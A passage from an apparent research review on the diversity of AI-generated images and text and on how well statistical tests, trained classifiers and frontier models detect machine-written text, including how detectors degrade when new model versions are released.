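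The last column shows results for the method the paper is named after. A language model first compares small groups of real conversations and lists the traits on which they differ. Software then draws a random combination of traits, weighted by how often they occur together in the real conversations, and the model plays a user with those traits. GPT-4o with this method covered more behaviours than GPT-5.5 without it, so choosing traits this way made more difference than using a newer model.

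More recent models can still be very repetitive on other tasks. Triaridis and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent with 3D design software, make a folding chair 20 times. The chairs were good but looked much alike. When the agent was told to make 20 chairs in one session, each different from the last, the chairs varied more but their average quality score fell from 82 to 71. Drawing traits at random from 160 real designs gave the most varied chairs and a quality score of 84. A GPT-6 model judged both quality and variety, so small differences in these scores mean little.

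### Newer image generators

An early comparison of image generators suggested that variety was improving. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) collected 24,591 human judgements of five models for *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*. Raters saw two sets of eight images of the same thing, such as apples, and decided which set varied more in a named feature, such as colour. In a pilot with sets of four images and known correct answers, raters were right 82.5% of the time when they knew which feature to compare and 30% when they didn't.

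Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 ranked highest, and no model did significantly worse than Imagen 2.5 or Muse 2.2. Albuquerque and colleagues interpret this as progress from older to newer models. But all five models date from 2024 or earlier. The ranking also compares the models only with one another, so it doesn't measure how close any of them came to the variety of real photographs.

*ACVA-Bench* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026), a test of more recent generators, suggests the opposite. Wang and colleagues had six generators each make three images for each of 150 abstract Chinese words, such as the words for loyalty and freedom. The prompt suggested no object or scene. A vision-language model checked whether each image conveyed the word's meaning. Another model described the visual metaphor in each image, so that Wang and colleagues could measure variety in both appearance and ideas. They classed a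 set of three images as low in diversity if it fell below the median of all 900 sets on both measures.

| Generator | Images that conveyed the concept | Distance between images | Distance between metaphors | Low-diversity sets, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 90.4% | 0.173 | 0.138 | 112 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 79.6% | 0.246 | 0.209 | 49 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | 53.6% | 0.228 | 0.194 | 65 |
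| GLM-Image | 48.7% | 0.274 | 0.262 | 19 |
| Qwen-Image | 12.7% | 0.297 | 0.280 | 26 |
| NextStep-1.1 | 10.2% | 0.286 | 0.198 | 37 |

GPT-Image-2 was the best at conveying concepts and the least varied by every measure in the table. It repeatedly drew wedding rings and hearts for marriage and a flying bird for freedom. Qwen-Image-2.0 conveyed concepts about four times as often as its predecessor, but its low-diversity sets rose from 26 to 65.

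Part of the narrowing is probably a side effect of models getting better. A generator that misunderstands a word can be wrong in many different ways, which looks like variety. Qwen-Image missed the concept in seven images out of eight, so its high distances deserve little credit. But improvement can't explain all of the narrowing. GLM-Image and Qwen-Image-2.0 conveyed concepts about equally often (the difference was not statistically significant), yet Qwen-Image-2.0 had more than three times as many low-diversity sets. A generator at that level of skill therefore doesn't have to be as repetitive as Qwen-Image-2.0.

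The table also can't show whether GPT-Image-2's images are less varied than people's drawings, because Wang and colleagues had no human drawings to compare. Many illustrators might draw wedding rings for marriage too. The sample is also small, with only three images per word.

Distances between images can also overstate variety. In 31% of NextStep-1.1's sets, the images looked different but expressed much the same metaphor. This may help reconcile the two studies, because a generator could draw apples in more colours than its predecessor and still use much the same metaphor for freedom every time.

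Larger sets give a similar impression of current generators. Triaridis and colleagues made ten images from each of 50 captions of ordinary photographs. They then computed Vendi scores, which could range from 1 to 10, using CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings.

| Generator | Caption alone, CLIP | Caption alone, DINOv2 | Rewritten as a varied set, DINOv2 | With sampled traits, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
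| GPT Image 2 | 2.37 | 2.16 | 4.32 | 6.73 |
| FLUX.2-flex | 2.64 | 3.25 | 4.44 | 6.77 |
| MAI-Image-2.5 | 3.23 | 3.77 | 4.55 | 6.68 |

Ten images generated from the caption alone had about as much variety as two to four completely different ones. GPT Image 2 was again the least varied. When a language model rewrote the caption in ten deliberately different ways, or added traits drawn from real photographs, the differences between generators nearly disappeared. All three could produce much more varied images than they did by default. These Vendi scores are only a rough guide, since Albuquerque and colleagues found that they agreed with human judgements of variety about 65% of the time, or 80% when the two models being compared differed more clearly.

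Older generators had low scores too. In *Breaking the Lock-in*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2026) also made ten images per prompt, using the names of 1,000 everyday categories, and got Vendi scores of 1.71 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, 1.88 for FLUX.1 dev and 1.59 for SANA 1.5. Because the prompts were different, these scores can't be compared with the newer ones to show a trend. Reducing the guidance weight to 2 raised the older models' scores to 2.05, 2.09 and 1.80, so part of the narrowness came from a setting that users of these open models can change.

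Kwon and colleagues also propose a cause inside the network. They ran Stable Diffusion 3 from 100 different starting noises per prompt and found that the average of its internal features over the whole picture became nearly identical across runs in the first few steps. This fixes the layout before the noise can have much influence. Weakening that average early on raised the Vendi score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 1.71 to 2.33, but made the images somewhat less realistic.

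They attribute the effect partly to the training objective, under which the best prediction from a very noisy image is close to the average of all images that fit the prompt. That can't be the only cause, because a model that made the best possible prediction at every step would, without guidance, reproduce the full variety of its data. Its predictions would diverge from one another as the noise cleared. They also suggest that the effect arises because neural networks learn broad patterns more easily than fine ones. If that bias is responsible, better training might reduce the lock-in, but a larger network with the same bias could still have it.

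## Detecting generated text from its statistics

Software has three ways to judge whether a person or a model wrote a text. It can measure how probable the text is under a language model, apply a classifier trained on human and generated examples, or prompt a leading general-purpose model to classify the text. Only the probability tests look directly for text that is too probable. The other two methods can use any difference between human and generated writing, including heavier use of em dashes.

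Most detectors give each text a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches a larger share of generated texts (recall) but also flags a larger share of human ones (the false positive rate). AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds as the chance that a random generated text scores higher than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A detector with a high AUROC can still fail badly at low false positive rates. Suppose a detector scores 5% of human texts above every generated text, and scores every generated text above the other 95%. Its AUROC is 0.95, but if its threshold is set to flag only 1% of human texts, it catches no generated ones. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, therefore reports recall at a 1% false positive rate first and AUROC second.

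### Tests of probability

The simplest test averages the log-probability that a language model gives to each token and flags text with a high average. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019), an early tool based on such statistics, marked up passages for human readers and raised the share of generated text they detected from 54% to 72%.

This test works only if generated text is more probable than human text, which isn't guaranteed. Zucchet and Linderman's result implies that a fully trained base model assigns its own unaltered samples about the same log-probability, on average, as the text it learned from. Generated text can be more probable when developers truncate the distribution, when post-training narrows it, or when the human text is unlike the training data.

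*DetectGPT* compares a text with slightly altered versions of itself instead. It hides random two-word spans until 15% of the words are missing, and a second model fills the gaps. After repeating this up to 100 times, it computes

d(x) = log p(x) − average log p(altered versions of x)

where p is the probability under the model suspected of writing the text. Dividing d by the standard deviation of the altered versions' log-probabilities gives the score. Suppose a passage has a log-probability of −200 and its altered versions average −215 with a standard deviation of 5. The score is 3, which suggests that the model wrote it. For human text the difference tends to be close to zero, because some changes raise the probability and others lower it.

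The paper compared both tests on text from five models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters.

| Average AUROC | News | Wikipedia paragraphs | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Comparison with altered versions | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The second test checks whether a text is a local peak, or more probable than its close neighbours. Such a text can be an ordinary sample that is far from the model's mode. The test also requires the suspected model's probabilities, which ChatGPT did not provide.

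Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, tackled another weakness of raw probability, which they call the capybara problem. If a user asks for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the answer will look improbable to a detector that hasn't seen the request. Their method, Binoculars, corrects for this with two closely related models:

score = actual surprise per token / expected surprise per token

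The actual surprise is the average negative log-probability of the text's tokens under one model. To get the expected surprise, the method takes every possible token at each position, weights its surprise under one model by its probability under the other, and sums the results. This estimates how surprising a machine's own choices would have been at the same positions. The score is the actual surprise divided by the expected surprise, and a low score suggests that a machine wrote the text. GPT-4's capybara passage had a high actual surprise of 2.20, but its expected surprise was about 3.0, so its score was only 0.73, well below the threshold of 0.901.

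Binoculars detected more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts in three collections at a false positive rate of 0.01%, without training on any of them. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) cites a test in which Binoculars had an AUROC of only 0.55 for text from Anthropic's Claude, but at least 0.88 for several other models.

The choice of scoring model also matters. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of Kazakh text, found that neither Binoculars nor *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), a more efficient relative of DetectGPT, did better than chance when a small Qwen model did the scoring. A small Gemma model raised the AUROC to as much as 0.98, though it had an advantage because two of the generators were also Gemma models.

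These tests therefore find text that is too probable under a particular model, which may not be too typical of human writing. For example, a famous speech would also look very probable if the scoring model had memorised it.

### Trained classifiers

To build a classifier, developers train a neural network on human and generated texts to tell the two apart. The network can use any feature that helps, and its developers may not know which ones it uses.

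*Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes a procedure for reducing false accusations by Pangram, a well-known commercial detector. The developers run an early version of the classifier on a large pool of human text and collect the texts it wrongly flags. For each one, they have a language model write a counterpart with a similar subject and length. They then train the network on both, so it has to learn differences other than the subject.

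In *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026), the company reports that its latest generation has a false positive rate of 0.0041%, about one human text in 24,000, and misses 0.34% of generated texts. It also reports an AUROC of 0.9916. A detector with those two error rates must have an AUROC of at least 0.996, so the three figures can't all come from the same test.

Independent tests of earlier versions broadly support these findings. In 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on passages people wrote before 2022 and passages three leading models wrote from short, plain prompts.

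| Detector | Human passages flagged, out of 495 | Generated passages missed, out of 297 |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPTZero | 0 | 2 |
| Originality.ai | 19 | 1 |

Even with zero errors in 495 passages, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 0.6%. GPTZero relies on how surprising the words are and how much the surprise varies, while the other two are trained classifiers, so a commercial detector can do well with either approach. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that free, open-source detectors can do far worse, flagging up to 78% of human text as generated.

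Error rates also depend on the genre and on which verdicts count as positive. Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026) report in *Pangram 3.3* that this version falsely flagged 0.02% of English academic writing but 0.49% of poetry, and that lists and technical manuals were also more prone to false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely labelled an essay "AI", but their false positive rates rose considerably when the study also counted the label "mixed".

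A good classifier can have a badly chosen threshold. One classifier in the Kazakh study had an AUROC of 0.998 but flagged 7.6% of human passages as generated at its default setting. Classifiers also need updating as new models appear. Pangram acknowledged in May 2026 that it had labeled some text from the latest models as human.

### Frontier models as judges

Until recently, general-purpose models were poor at detecting generated text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* that the best ones now match trained detectors. They gave each model one document and a fixed prompt, without examples or web access. They asked the model to list evidence with quotations, then estimate what share of the prose and of the ideas came from AI.

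The main test used 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully generated texts. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Carbon flagged one and Pangram none. (One of the authors works at Pangram's maker.)

On a smaller sample of 860 documents, accuracy on prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, barely better than guessing, to 75% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Across 61 models, accuracy correlated at 0.94 with an index of general capability. Capability may not be the only cause, since newer models have probably also seen more generated text, and more discussion of it, in training.

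Most of the remaining errors were on AI prose that expressed human ideas, where even Fable 5.2 was right only 81% of the time. The benchmarks classify any model-edited text as AI prose, and the lightest edits in one collection changed a median of 2% of the words. Many of these errors are therefore disagreements about what counts as AI writing.

The judges could have seen the public test documents in training, but this probably doesn't explain the result. On 200 newer stories, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. On 1,000 news articles published after the models' release, the judges agreed with Pangram 93–98% of the time. Nobody knows for certain who wrote those articles, so the second check can't measure accuracy.

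The judges' explanations suggest which signals they use. They cited hedged assertions as signs of AI prose, openly stated themes and morals as signs of AI ideas, and precise technical detail as a sign of human ideas. But these may not be the real reasons for their verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because a date placed it before language models, yet changing every year to 2026 in 190 documents altered no more of its verdicts than asking again about the unchanged documents.

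### The limit on any detector

A detector can only exploit differences that exist. "The detector flags this text" is an event, so recall can exceed the false positive rate by at most the total variation distance (TV) between human and model text, their largest difference in probability for any event:

recall ≤ min(false positive rate + TV, 1)

AUROC is the area under the curve of recall against the false positive rate. The area under this upper limit is

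AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and generated text is 0.5, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.875, or catch more than 51% of generated texts at a false positive rate of 1%. If TV is 0.1, the limits are 0.595 and 11%. Sadasivan and colleagues derived the AUROC bound in 2023 and argued that detection becomes impossible as models approach human writing.

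Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the distance grows with the amount of text. Suppose that 45% of human sentences and 55% of a model's sentences have some feature, that nothing else differs, and that sentences are independent. A detector that counts the feature does better as the text gets longer:

| Number of sentences | TV | Upper limit on AUROC | AUROC of the best detector |
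|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.595 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

In general, the number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance for a single sample. Halving that distance quadruples the text required. Sentences from one document are not independent, which raises the requirement further. The argument applies better to a social media account with hundreds of posts than to a single student essay, for which more samples may not be available, as *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out.

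In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, judging two passages together instead of one raised a simple classifier's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the classifier's scores followed bell curves with equal spread, doubling the evidence would have raised the AUROC only to about 0.81, so other features of the experiment may have contributed.

A judge's performance also gives a lower bound on TV. If a judge catches 97% of generated texts and flags 0.01% of human ones, TV is at least about 0.97 for those collections. Current models are therefore far from undetectable, at least in undisguised documents of several hundred words. *DetectGPT* suggested early on that TV might not shrink as models grow, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback might be part of the reason.

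But TV counts every kind of difference, so a high value need not mean that the writing is too typical.

### Which laboratory wrote a text

If all models drifted towards the same human average, their texts would be hard to tell apart. Desai and colleagues tested this with stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models made by 11 laboratories. Judges had to name the source without a list of candidates.

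| Judge | Correct laboratory: Anthropic, Google or OpenAI | Correct laboratory: the other eight | Correct model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The three best judges described each large laboratory's style in similar terms. They associated GPT with hedged claims, aphorisms and curly quotation marks; Claude with dry wit, quiet endings and spaces around dashes; and Gemini with piled-up adjectives, clichés and invented sources. Some of these traits, such as clichés, could be exaggerations of common human writing, but the spacing of dashes is just a habit.

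Trained classifiers can also identify which model wrote a text. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (Roy, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition in which the best system separated human from generated news articles perfectly. It scored 0.95 out of 1 at naming which of six models had written each generated article.

Some models appear to imitate others. The three best judges attributed at least 89% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Fable 5.2 correctly named Moonshot for 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6, the two releases before K3. The judges also attributed most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max to GPT.

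Judges may name a famous laboratory when they don't recognise a style. Desai and colleagues think this explains most of the other open-weight texts attributed to Claude, because the judges cited few of Claude's traits in them. But in texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, the judges cited the same dry wit as in Claude's own texts, and they cited it much less often for earlier Kimi and GLM models. A separate statistical analysis of style found the same shifts. This fits Anthropic's accusation that the makers of Kimi and GLM trained models on Claude's output, though similar style alone can't prove it.

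### Grammar and vocabulary after tuning

Counting the features of generated text is a more direct way to find out what distinguishes it. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, gave six models the first 500 words or so of thousands of human texts and asked for 500 more in the same style. They then compared each continuation with what the human author wrote next, using 66 features of grammar and style.

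GPT-4o used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", 5.3 times as often as people did. It used nominalisations, nouns such as "development" that come from verbs or adjectives, 2.1 times as often. All four tuned models shared this dense, noun-heavy style, but the two base versions of Llama 3 were much closer to human rates. Larger and smaller versions of the same model had similar styles, which fits the earlier evidence that size alone does little to make output more human.

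The overused clauses are common in human prose, so overusing them looks like exaggerating a common feature. Other differences don't fit that description. GPT-4o used passives that don't name who acted at about half the human rate. It also used words such as "barely" and "nearly" more than people did, while Llama used those words less. These are habits of particular models, and so is much of the vocabulary. GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did, and the word appeared in 23% of its texts. People rarely use it, so a model that stayed close to the human average would rarely use it either.

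The tuned models adapted too little to the type of text, which is the clearest sign of hyper-typicality in these results. They wrote in much the same dense style whether continuing a podcast, a film script or an academic article, and used words from literary fiction in all of them.

Newer studies still find these differences. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) compared seven tuned open models with people in five kinds of writing. All seven differed from people, and which came closest depended on the kind of writing, not the model's size. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written with language models had half as many pronouns as essays people wrote alone, and a third more adjectives. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31–56%.

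Linguistic features are a weaker signal when a model has only revised a person's text. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), they separated original scientific writing from model-edited versions with an AUROC of 0.65.

A model can vary its words within each text and still have a smaller overall vocabulary than people if it uses the same words in every text. This could reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that people use a larger vocabulary than models. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* found that, in one group of creative texts, models scored 191 and people 97 on a measure of lexical diversity based on repetition within a text. The first paper also counted the phrase "one of the most" 2,787 times in its collection of generated texts and 870 times in its human collection. This is a stock phrase in human writing,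 unlike "tapestry", so its overuse fits hyper-typicality better than the overuse of "tapestry" does.

The same mixture appears in published science. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) examined 15.1 million biomedical abstracts and compared each word's frequency in 2024 with a projection from its trend in 2021 and 2022. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The word was rare before, so its rise reflects a model's habit that spread. "Potential" was already common, and the share of abstracts containing it was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. That increase looks more like exaggeration of the usual academic style.

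The excess also gives a minimum for the share of abstracts that a language model had processed. Kobak and colleagues chose ten common style words, including "crucial" and "insights", and found that the share of abstracts with at least one of them was 13.4 percentage points above the projection. A separate set of 291 rarer words gave an excess of 13.6 points, so they estimate that models helped to write at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024. The method can't identify which abstracts these were, and it would also count abstracts by people who had picked up words that models overuse, though Kobak and colleagues expect that effect to be much smaller.

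## What a new model release does to text detectors

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, partly to give researchers time to study misuse. In its report on the release, the company said that a simple classifier based on word counts was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest version, but only 74% on text from the largest. This suggested that detection would get harder as models grew.

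The more powerful detector that OpenAI published that year now catches almost no text from recent models. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, ran it on scientific abstracts rewritten by such models. With a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, it caught a median of 0.1% of them. When they trained the same kind of network, RoBERTa-base, on text from each of those models, it caught a median of 99.9%. Newer text is therefore still detectable, and the old detector failed because it had learned to recognise GPT-2. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) notes that many papers still compare new detectors with this old one, and recommends comparing them with freshly trained classifiers instead.

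### Detection across 23 model versions

Nakajima and Mizuno took 4,000 abstracts published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018 and had 23 model versions rewrite them. The models came from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba and were released between June 2023 and August 2026. Each model reduced an abstract to a list of points, then expanded the list into a new abstract. The researchers converted curly quotation marks and similar typography to plain forms so that detectors couldn't rely on them. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts that the detector had not seen in training.

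In practice, a new model's text often reaches a detector before the detector's developers have any examples of it to train on. To imitate this, Nakajima and Mizuno also trained detectors only on text from earlier models by the same company.

| Versions in the training data | Median recall | Recall on GPT-5 | Recall on Muse-Glimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The version being judged | 99.9% | 100.0% | 97.4% |
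| The company's earlier versions only | 95.4%, without the two failures | 26.6% | 3.8% |

For 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors, a detector trained on earlier versions caught at least 85% of rewrites. The two exceptions, GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, each started a new generation. Muse-Glimmer was the first open-weight model in Meta's Muse family, and recall for the Meta model just before it had been 99.2%. Raising the allowed false positive rate to 5% increased recall to 57.9% for GPT-5 but only 14.0% for Muse-Glimmer.

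Neither a model's age nor its size explains the pattern. A detector trained only on Qwen2.5, from September 2024, still caught 86% of rewrites by Qwen3.8, released almost two years later. A detector trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of rewrites by any OpenAI model from GPT-5 onward. Detectors easily caught Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, but not Muse-Glimmer, which has 30 billion.

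### Favourite words

Detectors carried over well between versions with similar vocabularies. Nakajima and Mizuno measured how far apart two versions were with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

P and Q are the word frequencies in the two versions' rewrites, and M is their average. With base-2 logarithms, the JSD is 0 when the word frequencies are identical and 1 when the texts share no words. Suppose two versions used only the words "key" and "crucial". If one used them in a 60 to 40 ratio and the other in a 40 to 60 ratio, the JSD would be 0.03. With ratios of 90 to 10 and 10 to 90, it would be 0.53.

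Across all 253 pairs of versions, the rank correlation between the JSD and recall was −0.85. It was still −0.80 after controlling for the time between releases, the company and text length. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors. A much simpler detector, based only on which words occurred in each sentence, failed at the same two releases.

Detectors trained on newer models also failed on older ones. Those trained on the three GPT-5.6 models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. In 47 of 104 pairs of versions from the same company, the detector trained on the older version caught fewer than half of the newer version's rewrites. In 41 pairs, the detector trained on the newer version caught fewer than half of the older version's. If newer models differed from older ones only by writing more like people, a detector trained on their subtler text should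 easily catch the older models' cruder text. The results fit a change in writing habits between versions better than steady progress toward human writing.

These failures also suggest that the detectors rely mostly on the habits of particular models, since a sign of hyper-typicality shared by all models should have carried over from one to the next. They don't rule out a shared sign, however, because a detector trained on a single model may not learn it if the words that model overuses are easier to use. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars test for one such sign, text that is too probable, but they caught medians of only 4.3% and 2.5% of the rewrites. The rewrites were not much more probable than human abstracts, at least according to the small, old models that did the scoring.

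*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) similarly reports that the classifiers with the highest accuracy on one collection had overfitted to its peculiarities, while simpler linear classifiers performed more consistently on other topics and models.

### Training on every version at once

An institution could run a separate detector for each of the 23 versions and flag an abstract if any detector flags it. If the detectors' false positives were independent, this would flag 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%, of human abstracts. The actual figure was 11.9%, because the detectors often flagged the same abstracts. Nakajima and Mizuno compared this design with two stricter ones.

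| Design | Human abstracts flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, each allowed 1% false positives | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| 23 detectors, allowed 1% between them | 1.1% | 16.4% |
| One detector trained on all versions | 0.8% | 33.8% |

The single detector had only about 140 Muse-Glimmer rewrites in its training data, but training it on all the available rewrites did not help, and it then missed 37.9%. A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer alone missed 2.6%. Covering many models therefore seems to make a detector less sensitive to some of them. *MELD* (2026) describes a detector that can add new model families without extensive retraining, but it would still need examples of the new model's text.

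### A commercial detector

Nakajima and Mizuno also sent 400 rewrites from each version to Pangram 3.3.2. It flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, but the share of rewrites it labelled fully human ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. GPT-5 was the easiest to catch, although detectors trained on its predecessors had missed it. Pangram's developers had probably trained version 3.3.2 on GPT-5 text, but Muse-Glimmer came out about three months after that version.

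The share of rewritten abstracts that Pangram missed was not significantly related to the model's release date (rank correlation 0.25, p = 0.25). This counts against a steady fading of the signal, especially since Pangram's developers had more time to train on the older models. But with only 23 model versions, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6, so a moderate trend is still possible. The study also used abstracts from a single journal, so it can't show how detectable a new model's stories or essays would be, and it included no models from Anthropic or Google.

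*Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) found that a detector can perform poorly on a new model's text until the detector is updated. After GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, Ren and colleagues had it rewrite scientific abstracts and ran them through Pangram, which had been nearly perfect on older models. Pangram labelled only 34% of the abstracts as written or assisted by AI. Recall rose considerably after an update in May. Pangram's own test of GPT-5.4 had found 99.5% recall before the update. Ren and colleagues suggest that the length of the texts, their prompt and their choice of abstracts may explain the difference.

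### How much retraining restores

Retraining does not always restore recall to its earlier level. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) removed proofs and paragraphs of prose from mathematical papers written before ChatGPT. They asked a model to write each missing passage in the same style, given the rest of the paper. Their detector, SnapJudge, works from an image of the passage, which preserves the layout of formulas. They trained it on text from 15 models and tested it on two newer ones, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, at a threshold that flags 0.005% of human passages.

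| Passages | SnapJudge on five earlier leading models | SnapJudge before retraining | SnapJudge after retraining | Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, proofs | 78% | 20% | 75% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, proofs | 78% | 43% | 59% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Astra, prose | 86% | 22% | 64% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, prose | 86% | 27% | 60% | 22% |

Each new figure is based on about 100 passages, so it could be off by around ten percentage points. Retraining nearly restored recall for GPT-6 Astra's proofs but not for the other passages. This may be partly because the new examples made up only about 1.5% of the training data. But the number of examples can't fully explain this, because recall recovered more for GPT-6 Astra, with 269 examples, than for Opus 5.5, with 881. The newest models may also be harder to detect in this kind of writing.

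An unfamiliar model sometimes causes a smaller drop. When Huang and colleagues left one earlier model at a time out of training, a smaller version of SnapJudge lost only 4 to 7 percentage points of recall, at a looser threshold. A detector that read the papers' LaTeX source code lost 7 to 11 points. The researchers suspect that this detector had learned habits, such as which symbols a model puts around formulas, that vary between models and disappear when software turns the code into a page.

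Retraining also requires labelled examples, which developers can produce only once they have access to the new model. Ren and colleagues propose a method called test-time adaptation, which adapts the detector to the unlabelled texts that people submit. The detector trains on known human texts and a mixed batch of new submissions. It must label all the known texts as human, but as few of the submissions as possible. Human submissions resemble the known human texts, so they should keep the human label, while generated ones can lose it. The method therefore needs a group of texts. It works best when the generated ones resemble one another, so it exploits low variance more directly than an ordinary detector does.

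In tests on scientific abstracts, the adapted detector did about as well on an unfamiliar model as a detector trained on labelled text from that model. When a coding agent repeatedly revised a rewriting prompt to fool Pangram, Pangram's recall fell from 96% to 27%. The adapted detector still caught 93.3% of the same text.

The method has trouble if new human writing differs from the old. Ren and colleagues trained an ordinary detector on abstracts from 2010. It correctly labelled 85.9% of human sentences from that year but only 73.4% of those from 2020, before language models were in common use. An adapted detector that used known AI text as its reference, instead of human text, stayed at about 90% but was worse at catching generated text. Retraining on recent human writing is also difficult, because developers can no longer be sure that text published after 2022 is human.

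### Why other tests found almost no misses

In Epoch AI's test, described in the previous section, the same version of Pangram detected all 297 passages by three leading models. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) trained separate detectors on essays from OpenAI models ranging from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and found that, among several of these models, a detector trained on one model's essays also worked well on another's. These results do not contradict the failures above, because the tests differed in several ways.

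One difference between the tests is how much human writing remains in the passages. Epoch AI's passages came from short, plain prompts, so the models chose all the wording. Huang and colleagues tested SnapJudge on human passages that models had changed to different degrees, using a threshold that flags 0.01% of human text.

| What the model did | Proofs caught | Prose caught |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrote individual sentences | 0.7% | 1.7% |
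| Rewrote the whole passage | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| Wrote a new passage from an outline | 93.7% | 94.6% |

Nakajima and Mizuno found a milder version of this in a smaller experiment, even when each detector had been trained on text from the model it judged. Median recall was 97.3% with their two-step prompt, 88.1% with a prompt to rewrite in academic language, and 75.9% with a prompt only to improve clarity and coherence. But their main experiment used the two-step prompt, which is close to writing from an outline, so retained human wording probably doesn't explain most of Pangram's misses there.

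Detection rates also vary by genre. Pangram 4 caught 80% of mathematical prose by the five earlier leading models but only 36% of their proofs when given the LaTeX source. Formulas and standard phrases leave a model fewer choices of wording. Among the PNAS abstracts, Pangram missed 45.2% of rewrites in the health sciences and 26.5% in the social sciences.

A change of genre can make a detector flag human text as well as miss generated text. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* describes a detector that was nearly perfect until the topic or the generating model changed, and then labelled most human text as generated. The PNAS study could not have revealed this problem, because it set each threshold on human abstracts from the same journal. The problem isn't inevitable, since SnapJudge flagged at most 0.02% of human texts in four outside collections.

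Short passages give a detector less evidence. In the mathematical test, Pangram 4 caught a much smaller share of short passages than of long ones. SnapJudge still caught more than 80% of proofs and 88% of prose passages under 100 words, at a 0.1% false-positive threshold. PNAS limits abstracts to 250 words, so neither study tested long documents.

Part of the difference comes from Pangram's strict threshold. When Huang and colleagues loosened it to allow 0.1% false positives, recall on the LaTeX proofs rose from 36% to 88%. Most of the proofs Pangram had missed therefore scored higher than nearly all human passages, but below the default threshold. The new threshold depended on only three of the 3,000 human passages in the test, so the 88% figure is approximate.

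Results can also differ between texts that researchers generate and those they find online. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 generated and 200 human texts, including research abstracts and news articles, and both detectors classified every text correctly. They then tested the detectors on 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had reported as publishing AI-generated material. Pangram labelled 31.4% of these as human and GPTZero 30.4%. Both labelled the same 23 articles as human, and nobody has established whether people wrote them or both detectors misclassified them.

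## Generated faces and photographs: averageness, human judges and detectors

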